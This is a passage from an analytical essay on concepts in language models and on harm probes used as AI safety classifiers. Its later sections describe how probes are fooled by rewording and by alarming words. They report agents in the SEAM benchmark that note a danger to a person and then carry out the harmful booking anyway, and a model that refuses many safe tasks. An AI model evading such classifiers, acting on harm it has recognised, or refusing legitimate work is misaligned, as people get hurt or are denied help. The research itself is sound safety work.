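A harder problem is that any pass mark depends on the purpose of the test. *Representation in large language models* gives the example of BERT, which tended to judge that one sentence followed from another if all its words appeared in the other. This shortcut works on many standard tests, but BERT failed on sentences for which it gives the wrong answer. Those failures matter a great deal if we want to know whether BERT understands language, but hardly at all if we want to explain its good scores on the standard tests. The paper concludes that no single cut-off for robustness applies everywhere. Joshi and colleagues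 make a similar point about internal evidence. Sorting inputs into two groups requires less exact knowledge of a model's features than steering its behaviour, and editing its knowledge requires more.

Once someone has stated the purpose, whether a model is good enough for it is a question of fact. For example, a hospital may need an assistant that catches 99 out of 100 dangerous prescriptions, and a test can measure whether Model D does. A toy company might set a different mark and reach a different verdict on the same model. If a researcher reports only that the model "passed", neither the hospital nor the company can tell whether it meets their own mark, so the report should include the separate scores, the pass mark and the purpose behind it.

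## Do language models hold concepts by degrees?

A model that passes 70% of the tests for a concept might do so for very different reasons. Take the concept of a haiku, a poem whose three lines have five, seven and five syllables. "Partly having" this concept could mean at least three things:

- One representation is growing stronger. The model has a single internal state for haikus, which is still too weak for the harder tasks. Strengthening it would make the model better at defining, recognising and writing haikus, all at once.
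- The model has a patchwork of separate skills. It defines haikus with one mechanism and writes them with another, so it can be good at one and bad at the other.
- The model follows a shallow rule. It treats any three-line poem about nature as a haiku, and does well until someone shows it a nature poem with the wrong number of syllables.

Munakata and colleagues proposed that babies learn about hidden toys as a representation grows. A child who just repeats the last number word, by contrast, is following a shallow rule. There is evidence for all three patterns in language models.

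### Fodor's criteria as tests

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1998 that, among other requirements, concepts must apply to things in the world, combine into larger concepts, and cause a thinker's behavior. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, turned several of his criteria into tests. They tested image-processing networks, but later work on language models has met the same difficulty.

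They drew simple pictures in 18 classes with nonsense names such as "dax" and "blick". Each class combined one of three layouts, one of three shapes, and either clean or fuzzy edges. Then they asked four questions about five networks:

1. If only the layout of a picture changes, does the network's label change correctly?
2. Can the same probe find "horizontal" in every horizontal class, including classes it didn't see in training?
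3. If a researcher removes "horizontal" from the network's representation, do the shape and the edges survive?
4. Does removing "horizontal" reduce the network to guessing on horizontal classes, and leave its other labels alone?

The networks generally did well on the first three tests but failed the fourth. The information about layout was readable, reusable and separable, but removing it didn't affect the labels as it should have if it were a cause of them.

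The removal method may be at fault. It deletes one direction at a time, and Lovering and Pavlick mostly reported results after a single deletion. If a network stored the layout in several directions, it could have kept using the others. Lovering and Pavlick expected that newer methods would probably give different results.

### Defining a concept and using it

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, correctly explained the ABAB rhyme scheme. But when asked to fill in a missing word in an ABAB poem, it chose one that didn't rhyme. It then correctly said that the word didn't rhyme. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, named this kind of failure after Potemkin villages, fake settlements built to impress visitors.

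They argue that exams designed for people may not work on models. An exam covers only a tiny fraction of the possible questions about a concept. This is enough for people because they misunderstand concepts in a small number of predictable ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku's middle line has eight syllables will both define and write haikus wrongly, so one question can reveal the mistake.

More formally, an interpretation of a concept is a function *f* that marks each relevant piece of text, such as a poem or a definition, as valid (1) or invalid (0). Call the correct interpretation *f\**. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if it is a smallest set that meets this condition:

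if *f* is an interpretation that a person could have, and *f*(x) = *f\**(x) for every x in *S*, then *f* = *f\**

The condition covers only interpretations that people could have. If a model can misunderstand haikus in a way no person would, it may answer every question in *S* correctly and still be wrong about other poems.

To find out whether this happens, Mancoridis and colleagues asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could also use the concept. The models failed 40% of the time both when writing examples that met certain constraints and when editing examples. Their reported failure rate for classifying examples was 0.55, on a scale where 1 is the rate expected from guessing. Guessing would be wrong half the time, so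 this is an error rate of about 28%.

A critical post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that people also memorise definitions they can't apply. If so, a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either. The post also points out that the study had no human comparison group. (It halves all the failure rates to undo the scaling, but only the classification results had been scaled.)

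Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the first objection. They simulated a stricter exam, requiring a correct definition and several correctly classified examples, and found that models that passed it did only modestly better on further examples. But without a human comparison, we can't tell from this study how much wider the gap between defining and using a concept is in models than in people.

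### Does a model agree with itself?

A gap between defining a concept and using it could come from a patchwork of mechanisms or from a shallow rule. To tell these apart, one can ask a model for an example of the concept and then ask it, in a separate conversation, whether the example is good. A model with a consistent but mistaken rule should rate its own bad examples as good, whereas a model that writes and judges examples with different mechanisms may rate them as bad.

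On average, models contradicted themselves about 11% of the time, or 0.22 on the scale where 1 means guessing, but the rate varied widely between models. Although GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 failed about equally often at writing examples under constraints (38% and 41% of the time), GPT-4o contradicted itself about 32% of the time and Gemini less than 5%. GPT-4o's results therefore look more like a patchwork, and Gemini's more like a consistent misunderstanding. The comparison is rough because the writing tasks had constraints that the self-check didn't.

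Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, ran similar checks on ten models, most of them newer, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. They scored agreement from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect). The models scored 0.89 when judging their own examples of a concept and 0.67 when judging their own non-examples. The two scores average 0.78, which is 0.22 short of perfect, the same shortfall as in 2025.

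The two studies used different concepts, and GPT-4o, the least consistent model in the first, was close to perfect on several tests in the second. We therefore can't conclude that nothing had changed. The score evidently depends a great deal on which concepts and questions the researchers choose. Mancoridis and Hitzig also didn't repeat the original test of defining a concept and then using it, so their results don't show whether the gap between the two has narrowed.

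Mancoridis and Hitzig did find that consistency can be a bad sign. On a set of medical mistakes that doctors had checked, more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes, even after allowing for their scores on a medical exam. This could happen because a model applies the same wrong idea when it writes and when it checks, or because it tends to approve whatever it reads, and they say that their tests don't fully separate the two. The association held only between models; within a single model, greater consistency on a medical concept didn't predict more mistakes about it.

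*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a shallow rule. The models detected when a definition put a term in the wrong context, but they judged definitions unreliably when the context was right. For example, such a model might reject a definition of "regression testing" that talks about statistics, but accept one that leaves out the purpose of the tests. It has learned which words belong together, but not exactly how the things they describe are related.

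For concepts such as distance, the form of the question matters too. *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models* (2026) reports moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions but inconsistent answers to yes/no questions. Adding real measurements to the questions didn't help, even when the questions also included the distance threshold, so a lack of facts or of a definition can't fully explain the models' difficulty.

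### Recognising a concept from a description

The results look more favourable when a model has to name a concept from its description. In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) showed models example descriptions with their answers, then asked for the word that matched a new description, such as "Earth's natural satellite". Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, got 79.5% right after one example and 89.5% after 24, and improved little with more.

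Xu and colleagues also tried to mislead the model by including the description they were testing in the prompt, paired with a wrong answer such as a capital letter. With no other examples, the model copied the wrong answer. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it gave the right word more often, so it wasn't simply looking up the description in the prompt.

They then measured how similar the model's representations of the concepts were to one another. This pattern of similarities became more stable with more examples. Its correlation with the pattern after 120 examples rose from 0.80 after one example to 0.97 after 24, and the model's accuracy rose almost in parallel. The similarities had a correlation of 0.78 with people's judgements of how alike two concepts are, compared with 0.46 for an older method that gives each word a fixed list of numbers.

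We would expect this if a single representation of each concept became clearer as the model received more context. But the extra examples may have clarified the task instead of the concepts. After one example, a model may not know whether to answer "moon", "the Moon" or "a moon of Earth", and the researchers counted only exact matches. They also didn't alter the representations, so the experiment doesn't show that the stable pattern produced the answers.

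### One concept in three formats

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, did alter them. They studied seven relations between words, such as opposites and plurals, in four open models. Each relation appeared in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple choice in English.

They selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that carry information from one token to another, in two ways. First, they looked for heads that cause the model to perform the task. They took a prompt with scrambled examples, such as "house → cold", and replaced one head's output with its average output on intact prompts. A head counted as important if this made the right answer more likely. The sum of the most important heads' outputs is called a function vector. Second, they looked for heads that track the relation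 itself, meaning heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever the prompts' format. The sum of these heads' outputs is called a concept vector.

The top 20 heads from each method had 0, 1, 1 and 4 heads in common in the four models. If a model used a single representation of "opposite", the two methods should mostly have found the same heads. The function vector for opposites in open-ended questions was also nearly orthogonal to the one in multiple-choice questions, meaning they pointed in almost unrelated directions. The concept vectors were more stable between formats, though they also kept some trace of the format.

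The researchers then added each vector to a model's activations while it processed a prompt that mixed two tasks, giving opposites and translating into French. The last word was "salty". Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave a probability of 49% to the start of a French translation and 2% to "sweet". The table shows which token gained the most probability when they added a vector for "opposite".

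| Format the vector came from | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended, English | "sweet", up 56 points | "sweet", up 49 points |
| Open-ended, French | Start of a French word for "sweet", up 31 points | "sweet", up 54 points |
| Multiple choice, English | An opening bracket, up 53 points | "sweet", up 35 points |

The function vector from multiple-choice questions made the model start a multiple-choice answer, so it stood for something more like "opposite, in multiple-choice format". The strongest influences on the answer were specific to a format, which is good evidence of a patchwork. Function vectors do well on the use criterion for representation but badly on uniformity.

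Concept vectors worked across formats, but their effects were usually smaller than those of function vectors in a matching format, and they did very little unless the prompt already contained examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues suggest two explanations. The concept vector may detect the relation and pass it on to function vectors, which carry out the task. In that case, the model would have one concept of "opposite" with several ways of acting on it. Or the concept vector may be a backup that the model doesn't normally need. Their experiments don't show which explanation is right.

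### Concepts during training

If concepts come in degrees, we might expect them to grow as a model trains. Researchers can look for this in models such as Pythia, a family of open models whose developers saved copies, called checkpoints, throughout training.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic concepts, such as parts of speech and types of name, through 19 checkpoints of two Pythia models. They trained a probe for each concept at each checkpoint and measured how much the model's prediction error would change if its activations moved slightly in the directions the probe uses. If the error is unusually sensitive to those directions, training is probably acting on them.

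They compare a probe's directions with the same number of random ones:

engagement = log₂ (share of the sensitivity in the probe's directions ÷ share expected by chance)

Concept Energy = engagement for the real probe − engagement for a control probe

The control probe learns random labels, such as calling every "table" a verb, so subtracting its score removes whatever comes from memorising individual words. Suppose a probe's directions make up 1% of the space but have 8% of the sensitivity. Its engagement is log₂(8/1), or 3. If the control probe's directions also make up 1% of the space but have 2% of the sensitivity, its engagement is 1, and the Concept Energy is 3 − 1, or 2.

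Concept Energy usually peaked before the probe's accuracy rose fastest, which suggests that training acts on a concept before a probe can easily read it. But the order depended on how the researchers assigned the energy a point in training. The table shows how many concepts had their energy come before the rise in the probe's accuracy, at about the same time, or after it.

| Date used for Concept Energy | Smaller model (earlier / same / later) | Larger model (earlier / same / later) |
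|---|---|---|
| Earliest clear peak | 11 / 1 / 0 | 9 / 2 / 1 |
| Highest peak | 8 / 2 / 2 | 7 / 3 / 2 |
| Half of the total positive energy | 4 / 5 / 3 | 4 / 5 / 3 |

About 45% of the energy curves for individual layers had more than one peak, so training acted on many concepts at more than one point. Wang and colleagues also warn that Concept Energy doesn't show that a model uses a concept.

To write "the keys to the cabinet are", a model has to keep track of whether the subject is singular or plural. In the smaller model, a probe for this improved fastest at around step 300 of 143,000, but the model's own grammar improved fastest later, between steps 1,000 and 2,000. We would expect this delay if the representation was at first too weak to affect behaviour, but also if it was ready early and later layers took longer to learn to use it.

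Behaviour can also fade while a probe's score stays high. The larger model's predictions came closest to plain word frequencies at step 128, then moved away as the model learned to use more of the context. A probe could still read word frequencies from its activations long afterwards. Someone who looked only at the probe would conclude that the model had learned about word frequency and kept it, though its predictions alone might suggest that it had outgrown it.

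### Gradual or sudden?

Concepts can appear both gradually and suddenly, depending on what researchers measure and how often. The network that learned to add numbers around a circle improved suddenly on new sums, though the rule behind the improvement had formed gradually. The Pythia results are harder to interpret because even a smooth rising curve has a steepest section. There is no checkpoint between steps 1,000 and 2,000, so the grammar results can't show whether the model improved steadily or all at once in that interval.

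Whether a concept seems to appear suddenly or gradually also depends on the scale of the graph. For the seven concepts about grammar and meaning, Concept Energy mostly peaked between steps 64 and 1,000, within the first 1% of training. This rise looks sudden when training steps are evenly spaced. On the study's graphs, where each checkpoint doubles the number of steps, it spans about four checkpoints and looks gradual.

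Researchers also get different answers about how much of a model's activations it needs. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) split the activations of seven models into components and looked for small sets that would preserve something about the original. They call these components concepts, but a component needn't match any human idea.

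The researchers typically had to keep 73.0% of the components to reproduce the activations themselves, but only 6.6% (counting partly kept components as fractions) to preserve the model's predictions. With that 6.6%, accuracy fell by just 0.8 percentage points, even though the rebuilt activations looked almost nothing like the originals. Their squared error was 96% of what it would have been if the researchers had replaced every activation with the average one. Much of what a probe could read may therefore make little difference to what the model predicts next.

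The gap may be partly an artefact, since the researchers used the same penalty for keeping components even though the goals were measured on different scales. They also tested only one predicted token per text. Bernas and colleagues don't say when any component became sufficient, and the trends differed between models. In the Pythia models, keeping only the selected components disturbed the predictions more at later checkpoints, while in EuroBERT-210M, a multilingual model, it disturbed them less.

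### Telling the three patterns apart

The evidence for a single growing representation comes mainly from following one ability over time or across prompts, while the evidence for a patchwork comes from comparing different abilities in a finished model. These results are compatible because each piece of a patchwork could grow gradually, and some pieces could be shallow rules.

A better test would strengthen one internal state and measure several abilities at once. For example, researchers could amplify the state that seems to represent haikus and check whether the model gets better at defining, recognising and writing them. If all three abilities improve, the model probably relies on a shared representation that was too weak. If only one improves, the model more likely uses a separate mechanism for each ability. If the model becomes more confident that every three-line nature poem is a haiku,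 including those with the wrong number of syllables, the state probably represents a shallow rule.

The experiment with "salty" comes closest to this, but it tested only one ability, giving an opposite, in three question formats. Defining a concept, giving examples of it and explaining it may differ from one another much more than those formats do.

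## What does a probe for harm detect?

There is no simple test for whether a request is harmful, as there is for showing that a poem isn't a haiku, where counting syllables is enough. A probe for harm therefore has to learn from examples that people have labelled, and it may detect harm or something else that was correlated with harm in those examples.

### How a probe works

The simplest kind is a linear probe. It takes the activations at one layer, often those for the request's last token, and computes:

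p = σ(w·h + b)

Here *w·h* is the multiply-and-add total for the activations *h* and a direction *w*. The number *b* shifts every total up or down. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns the shifted total into *p*, a number between 0 and 1 that serves as the probability that the request is harmful. In the earlier example, the activations (2, 5, 1) and the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8) gave a total of 2. If *b* is −1, the shifted total is 1 and *p* is 0.73.

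Training adjusts only *w* and *b*, in small steps, to lower the total penalty. The penalty for each request is −log(p) if the request is harmful and −log(1 − p) if it is harmless, so a *p* of 0.73 gives a penalty of 0.31 for a harmful request and 1.31 for a harmless one. The language model's weights stay frozen, so the same request always produces the same activations.

Researchers then score the probe on requests they kept out of training. Accuracy is the share of these requests it classifies correctly at a fixed threshold, such as calling a request harmful if *p* is above 0.5. AUC is the chance that the probe gives a random harmful request a higher score than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A probe can have an AUC of 1 and still miss every harmful request, because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Lowering *b* from −1 to −3 would reduce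 *p* in the example from 0.73 to 0.27, and the probe would now call the request harmless. But the scores of all other requests would fall too, in the same order, so the AUC wouldn't change.

### Is the probe doing the work itself?

Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations per token at each layer. If a researcher trains a linear probe on 1,000 requests, some direction will almost always fit the labels perfectly, even if the labels came from coin tosses, because the probe has more multipliers to adjust than requests to fit. A perfect fit on the training requests is therefore very little evidence that the probe detects harm. Testing it on new requests gives better evidence, but the probe may still be relying on particular words from the training requests.

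A control task measures how well a probe can do by memorising. The researcher trains the same kind of probe on random labels for words, as in the Pythia study. If a probe scores 95% at telling nouns from verbs and 60% on the control task, its accuracy on nouns and verbs probably comes mostly from the model's representations. If the control score is 93% instead, that accuracy may come from the probe memorising the labels.

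This check wouldn't catch a harm probe that responds to the word "poison", because that word does appear more often in harmful requests. The method in *Conditional probing*, by Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), could. They train one probe on a fixed list of numbers for each word, and a second on those numbers plus the model's activations. The difference between the two probes' scores measures what the activations add to the words alone. They used the method to study grammar, but it would work for harm too. If the second probe did no better than the first, a developer could replace it with a program that uses only the words.

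A removal test checks whether the model uses what the probe reads, which is the criterion of use. If *w* has length 1, as it does in the example, the researcher can remove that direction from the activations like this:

h′ = h − (w·h)w

Removing the probe's direction changes the activations (2, 5, 1) to (0.8, 5, −0.6), which makes the multiply-and-add total 0. The total becomes 0 for every other request too, so the probe can no longer distinguish between requests. If the model then can't identify who might get hurt, and removing random directions doesn't have this effect, the model was probably using the probe's direction.

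### Familiar and unfamiliar requests

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested harm probes on seven open models. Their probes were support vector machines, which also draw a boundary between two groups but choose it differently. The harmless requests came from general datasets such as Alpaca, and the harmful ones came from datasets built for safety testing.

Accuracy was above 98% when the test requests came from the same collections as the training requests. The researchers then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful collection, and tested them on other collections. Accuracy was between 79% and 95% on the new harmless requests, but at most 44% on the new harmful ones. One probe on Gemma 3 27B scored 0% on new harmful requests because it classified all of them as harmless.

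Guessing would have got about half of the harmful requests right, so a score of 0% shows a strong lean towards "harmless", not an absence of information. The harmful requests may still have scored higher than the harmless ones while falling below the threshold. Wang and colleagues report accuracy but not AUC, so their results don't show whether this happened. A company that relied on the probe would have missed the harmful requests either way, but a badly placed threshold is much weaker evidence about what the activations contain than a failure to separate the two kinds of request would be.

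The researchers also trained a classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases, not a model's activations. On familiar collections, its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and was mostly above 95%. Vocabulary is therefore nearly enough to tell these collections apart. But this doesn't show that the probes relied on vocabulary, since they could have got the same answers in another way.

To find out what the probes relied on, the researchers had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each request with something harmless while keeping the sentence pattern, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". They then had GPT-4o reword the harmless versions to change the pattern but keep the meaning. The table shows the accuracy of probes trained on Alpaca and on AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests. In the last two columns, the right answer is always "harmless".

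| Model | Original requests | Harmless content, same pattern | Harmless content, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes classified about three-quarters of the bread-style requests as harmful, but rewording the requests without changing their meaning reversed most of those classifications. The probes also misclassified 40–80% of harmless questions containing alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process", which is about stopping a computer program.

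This is good evidence that the probes responded to sentence patterns and alarming words. It would be stronger if the researchers had also reworded the harmful requests, because a probe that called anything unfamiliar harmless would also improve after the rewording. The results on new collections suggest that these probes tended to do this. Some of the swapped requests may also have been strange, since the instructions to GPT-4o asked for similar-sounding replacements and gave the example of changing "launder money" to "lauder clothes".

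### What this leaves open about the model

Wang and colleagues also asked three of the models directly whether requests were safe. The models classified between 96.5% and 100% of them correctly, including requests from the two harmful collections that the probes had done badly on. So a probe's failure doesn't show that the model can't recognise harm. In the probes' training data, harmful and harmless requests differed in both harm and sentence pattern, and nothing in the training favoured using harm to tell them apart.

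The direct test was easy, though, because the researchers asked about the original requests, not the bread-style ones or the Python question. The models might have done well partly because they, too, were responding to vocabulary.

Wang and colleagues also plotted the activations and found that harmful requests and their harmless versions landed close together. They conclude that sentence structure shapes the activations more than meaning does. But their plots show only the two directions in which the activations vary most, and harm could have its own direction that accounts for much less of the variation.

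Another possibility is that a model doesn't fully work out whether a request is harmful until something prompts it to. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after each request telling the model to begin its reply by classifying the input as malicious or benign. They read the activations at the end of this instruction and tested each probe on a collection left out of its training. For Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC rose from about 0.81 to 0.91 on one of the harmful collections that the earlier probes had failed on. The average gain over nine collections was 3.8 points.

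When David and Fomin called the classes "A" and "B" without saying what they meant, the average gain was still 3.6 points. The gain is therefore not good evidence that the instruction made the model think about harm. Preparing to sort the request seems to have made the groups easier to separate, whatever the model was supposed to sort it by. The effect was similar in a Gemma model and small in a Qwen model whose scores were already high. David and Fomin don't claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

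### Better data and better probes

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on a single harmful collection and read the last layer, which could explain the probes' poor results. They also tried other layers, but accuracy on new harmful requests never rose above 46%. Replacing the support vector machine with a small neural network did not improve results on the bread-style requests. These checks make it less likely that the choice of layer or classifier caused the poor results, but all these probes had the same narrow training data.

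In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested the role of the data more directly, using pairs of requests, one harmful and one legitimate, on the same topic and in similar words. For example, a request to adapt a malicious program to attack someone can use the same technical terms as a request to analyse the program after an attack.

Schwarz first trained linear probes on a broad mix of harmful and harmless requests. The probes had an AUC of at least 0.996 on other broad data, but between 0.70 and 0.86 on the main set of 70 pairs. With thresholds chosen on the broad data, they flagged 94–100% of the harmful requests in the pairs, but also 69–99% of the harmless ones.

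The probes detected more than the topic, however. They scored the harmful request higher than its harmless partner in 83–93% of the pairs. Word-counting classifiers trained on the same broad data were close to guessing on the pairs, with AUCs of 0.54 and 0.57. The activations therefore gave the probes some information about harm that word counts didn't, but the topic affected the scores so much that no single threshold separated harmful requests from harmless ones well.

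Schwarz's probes also wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless questions with alarming vocabulary, which came from the same collection as the Python question. The probes in the earlier study had flagged 40–80%. Evidently, only some harm probes are overly sensitive to alarming words.

Training on matched pairs improved the probes a great deal. For three of the models, it raised the AUC on new pairs from the main set to at least 0.98, and the probes still scored between 0.93 and 0.98 on two other sets. So the objection about narrow data is largely right. But word-counting classifiers trained on the pairs also reached about 0.95. Language models wrote the pairs and may have left clues in the wording that both kinds of classifier could learn.

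*Prompt-injection* probes, which are trained to detect instructions planted in a text to hijack a model that reads it, show a similar improvement. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) reports that, in applications used in training, false alarms on matched harmless examples fell from 80% to 17%, mainly because such examples were added to the training data.

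*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) gives a more favourable picture of simple probes. With only 100 examples of each kind, a single direction separated harmful from harmless requests with an average AUC of 0.982 across 12 small models. The AUC differed by at most 0.003 between ordinary models and versions without the usual refusal mechanism, so the probe wasn't just detecting that the model was about to refuse. However, Schwarz's probes scored even higher on broad data but failed on the pairs. A high AUC shows that a direction tracks harm only if the harmless requests are similar enough to the harmful ones.

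### Probes in use

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both reported in January 2026 on probes they had built for their own products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes trained to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training requests were short, but some of the test inputs contained around 900,000 tokens, mostly ordinary code. A plain linear probe, which averages its score over all tokens, missed 99% of the harmful requests in these long inputs. A probe that averaged over ten tokens at a time and took the highest result missed 3%.

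So the objection that a better probe might succeed where a simple one fails is also right, at least for long inputs. The improved probe wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding requests and 6.7% of legitimate security questions that resembled attacks. It still missed 42% of requests that another model had disguised for a test. These results come from test data, but Kramár and colleagues say their findings shaped the probes Google now uses in Gemini.

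*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports results on real traffic for a linear probe on the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe is meant to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In earlier tests on a related model, reading every layer worked better than reading only some. When the probe's score is high, a second classifier scores the exchange, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block it.

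For a month starting in December 2025, the researchers ran this system in the background on users' conversations. The probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the whole system marked 0.05% for refusal, or roughly one in 110 of those the probe passed on. People who spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to defeat the system found one serious weakness. These results are strong evidence that the system is useful. But the traffic figures don't show how many harmful exchanges it missed, and most of what the probe passed on was apparently acceptable.

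That is fine for a first check, which can respond to a suspicious topic and leave the harder judgement to the second classifier. It also keeps the extra compute low, at about 1% according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. Saving compute seems to be the main advantage of probes in general. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared probes with separate models that read the conversation. The probes had AUCs of 0.965–0.982 and the separate models 0.995–0.996, but the probes needed much less compute. A probe can therefore be a good product without giving its developer any special insight into the model's concept of harm.

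### Recognising harm and producing it

Even a perfect probe would measure only one ability connected with harm. Orgad and colleagues compared four such abilities: producing harmful content, refusing requests, detecting harm and explaining it.

Researchers estimated how much each of a model's weights contributed to harmful answers, excluded those that also mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the largest remaining contributors to zero. Removing only 0.0005–0.001% of the weights, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion, sharply reduced harmful answers. The altered models often refused requests to detect or explain harm, but after accounting for these refusals, the researchers found both abilities largely intact. The ability to refuse could also survive damage to the ability to produce harmful content, and vice versa.

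The method doesn't isolate every ability. When the researchers tried to remove factual knowledge in the same way, they couldn't separate that knowledge from the model's other abilities.

Orgad and colleagues connect their results to the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's distinction between knowing how to do something and knowing that something is so. A doctor who treats poisonings may not know how to make a poison, but we wouldn't say she only partly has the concept of harm. So a model that can no longer produce harmful content needn't have lost any of the concept.

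The weights that mattered most for detecting harm were largely different from those that mattered most for explaining it, a less prominent result that bears more directly on the concept of harm. This would make sense if a model's grasp of harm consisted of separate skills. But the difference may also partly reflect the type of output, since answering "harmful" is very different from writing a paragraph about risks.

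Producing harmful content seems more unified. When researchers removed weights they had identified from one kind of harm, such as malicious software, the model also produced less of other kinds, such as hate speech. These weights became easier to separate as developers trained models to behave safely, and the altered models also refused harmless questions about money more often. The different harms may be connected because developers taught the model to refuse them all, rather than because the model has a general concept of harm.

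### Recognising harm and causing it

A colleague asks an AI agent to book a spa session for Mei Lin. The booking page describes a session in a hot tub at 40°C. According to Mei's client record, she is 22 weeks pregnant and should avoid water above 38°C. Neither document is alarming by itself, so the agent has to combine them to see the danger.

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) contains 600 such scenarios for agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. Each has a safe version that differs in one detail, such as a tub at 32°C. In another version, the user states the danger explicitly in the instructions. The table shows the range of results for six general-purpose models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning.

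| Result | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Carried out the harmful action when the danger was only on screen | 70.9–91.6% | 17.5–51.9% |
| Carried it out when the user had stated the danger | 7.4–22.0% | 1.1–6.4% |
| Completed the safe version | 93.1–99.6% | 91.8–98.0% |

The researchers also showed some of the models the same pages and asked whether to proceed or stop. With reasoning, the models said to stop in 90–97% of the harmful cases and 9–15% of the safe ones. As agents, they carried out 18–51% of the harms, and in 81–89% of the cases where they did so, they said to stop when asked. The invented Model C, which judged 95 out of 100 requests correctly and acted wrongly on half of them, is therefore fairly realistic.

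Some models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 carried out none of the harmful actions, but it completed only 78% of the safe tasks. GPT-6.1 Sol, on its lowest reasoning setting, carried out 3.6% of the harmful actions and completed 84% of the safe tasks.

Most of the agents apparently detected the danger and acted anyway. In at least 81% of the harmful runs of one DeepSeek model, the agent wrote down the conflict before it confirmed the action. One agent booked an MRI scan for a patient with a pacemaker after writing that the scan would be dangerous for that patient.

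But some of these agents may have lost track of the danger, because at each step they received only the latest screenshots, without their earlier reasoning. The researchers stopped another DeepSeek model at the final page and asked whether the action should go ahead. It said to stop in 29–45% of harmful cases when the fact about the person was on the booking site's record, but in only 2–14% when it had read the fact in an earlier email.

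The researchers also replaced some of the safety limits with budget limits, such as a maximum price for a tour. When the limit appeared only on screen, the same DeepSeek model broke the budget limit in 100% of runs without reasoning and 93% with it. In the matching safety tasks, it carried out the harm in 82% of runs without reasoning and 53% with it. If the model had been indifferent to harm in particular, it should have broken the budget limits less often than the safety limits. Zhou and colleagues conclude that agents make poor use of facts they see only on screen, but use safety facts slightly better than others.

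### Having the concept and caring about harm

Someone who plans to poison a rival needs the concept of harm to make the plan. She knows who will suffer, and she may hide the antidote because she understands what it would do. But the concept doesn't motivate her to stop. By contrast, a toddler who bursts into tears when another child is hurt wants the hurting to stop but may understand little about what caused it or how to prevent it.

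The abilities that clearly belong to the concept of harm include recognising harm in unfamiliar wording, working out who would suffer and how badly, and seeing what would prevent it or whether someone's permission matters. Refusing a request or abandoning a task also depends on motivation, or on something that plays the same role in a model. A model can also refuse with almost no concept of harm, as in the case of Model A, which refuses any request that mentions poison.

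The ability to notice harm in the middle of another task is harder to classify. If an agent recognises the danger to Mei only when someone asks about it, the concept is less available to it than to a careful human assistant, so its mastery is limited. But if the agent overlooks budgets just as often, the cause is probably its memory or attention, and the failure is weak evidence about its concept of harm or its motivation. Motivation is the most likely explanation only when the agent goes ahead while aware of the danger.

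A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the screens the same and changing the agent's goal, asking it to go through the bookings and list those that would worry an insurer. If the agent lists Mei's session, it can combine the facts during a long task, and its decision to book the session probably reflects its priorities. If it leaves her off the list, we can't yet tell whether it would have given the risk priority had it combined the facts.

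A reminder is a weaker test. When Zhou and colleagues added one sentence telling a DeepSeek model to check the screen for anything unsafe before acting, harmful actions fell from 77.6% to 55.5% without reasoning and from 50.0% to 28.3% with reasoning. One sentence can't have taught the model what harm is, so the model must already have had abilities it wasn't using. But the reminder could have worked by directing the model's attention or by making safety a higher priority.

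If researchers label requests by whether a model refused them, the probe will learn to detect what the model tends to refuse, which depends on its developer's rules as well as on harm. Labels based on who would get hurt are harder to produce, but researchers need them if the probe's score is meant to be evidence about the concept of harm.

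## What does the label on a feature claim?

A researcher who trains a probe for harm chooses that concept before training. The features of a sparse autoencoder get their labels only after training, so a label such as "harmful requests" is a guess about what the feature represents.

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

Researchers run a language model over a large amount of text, record its activations at one layer, and train the autoencoder to rebuild them in two steps. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, slightly simplified, the steps are:

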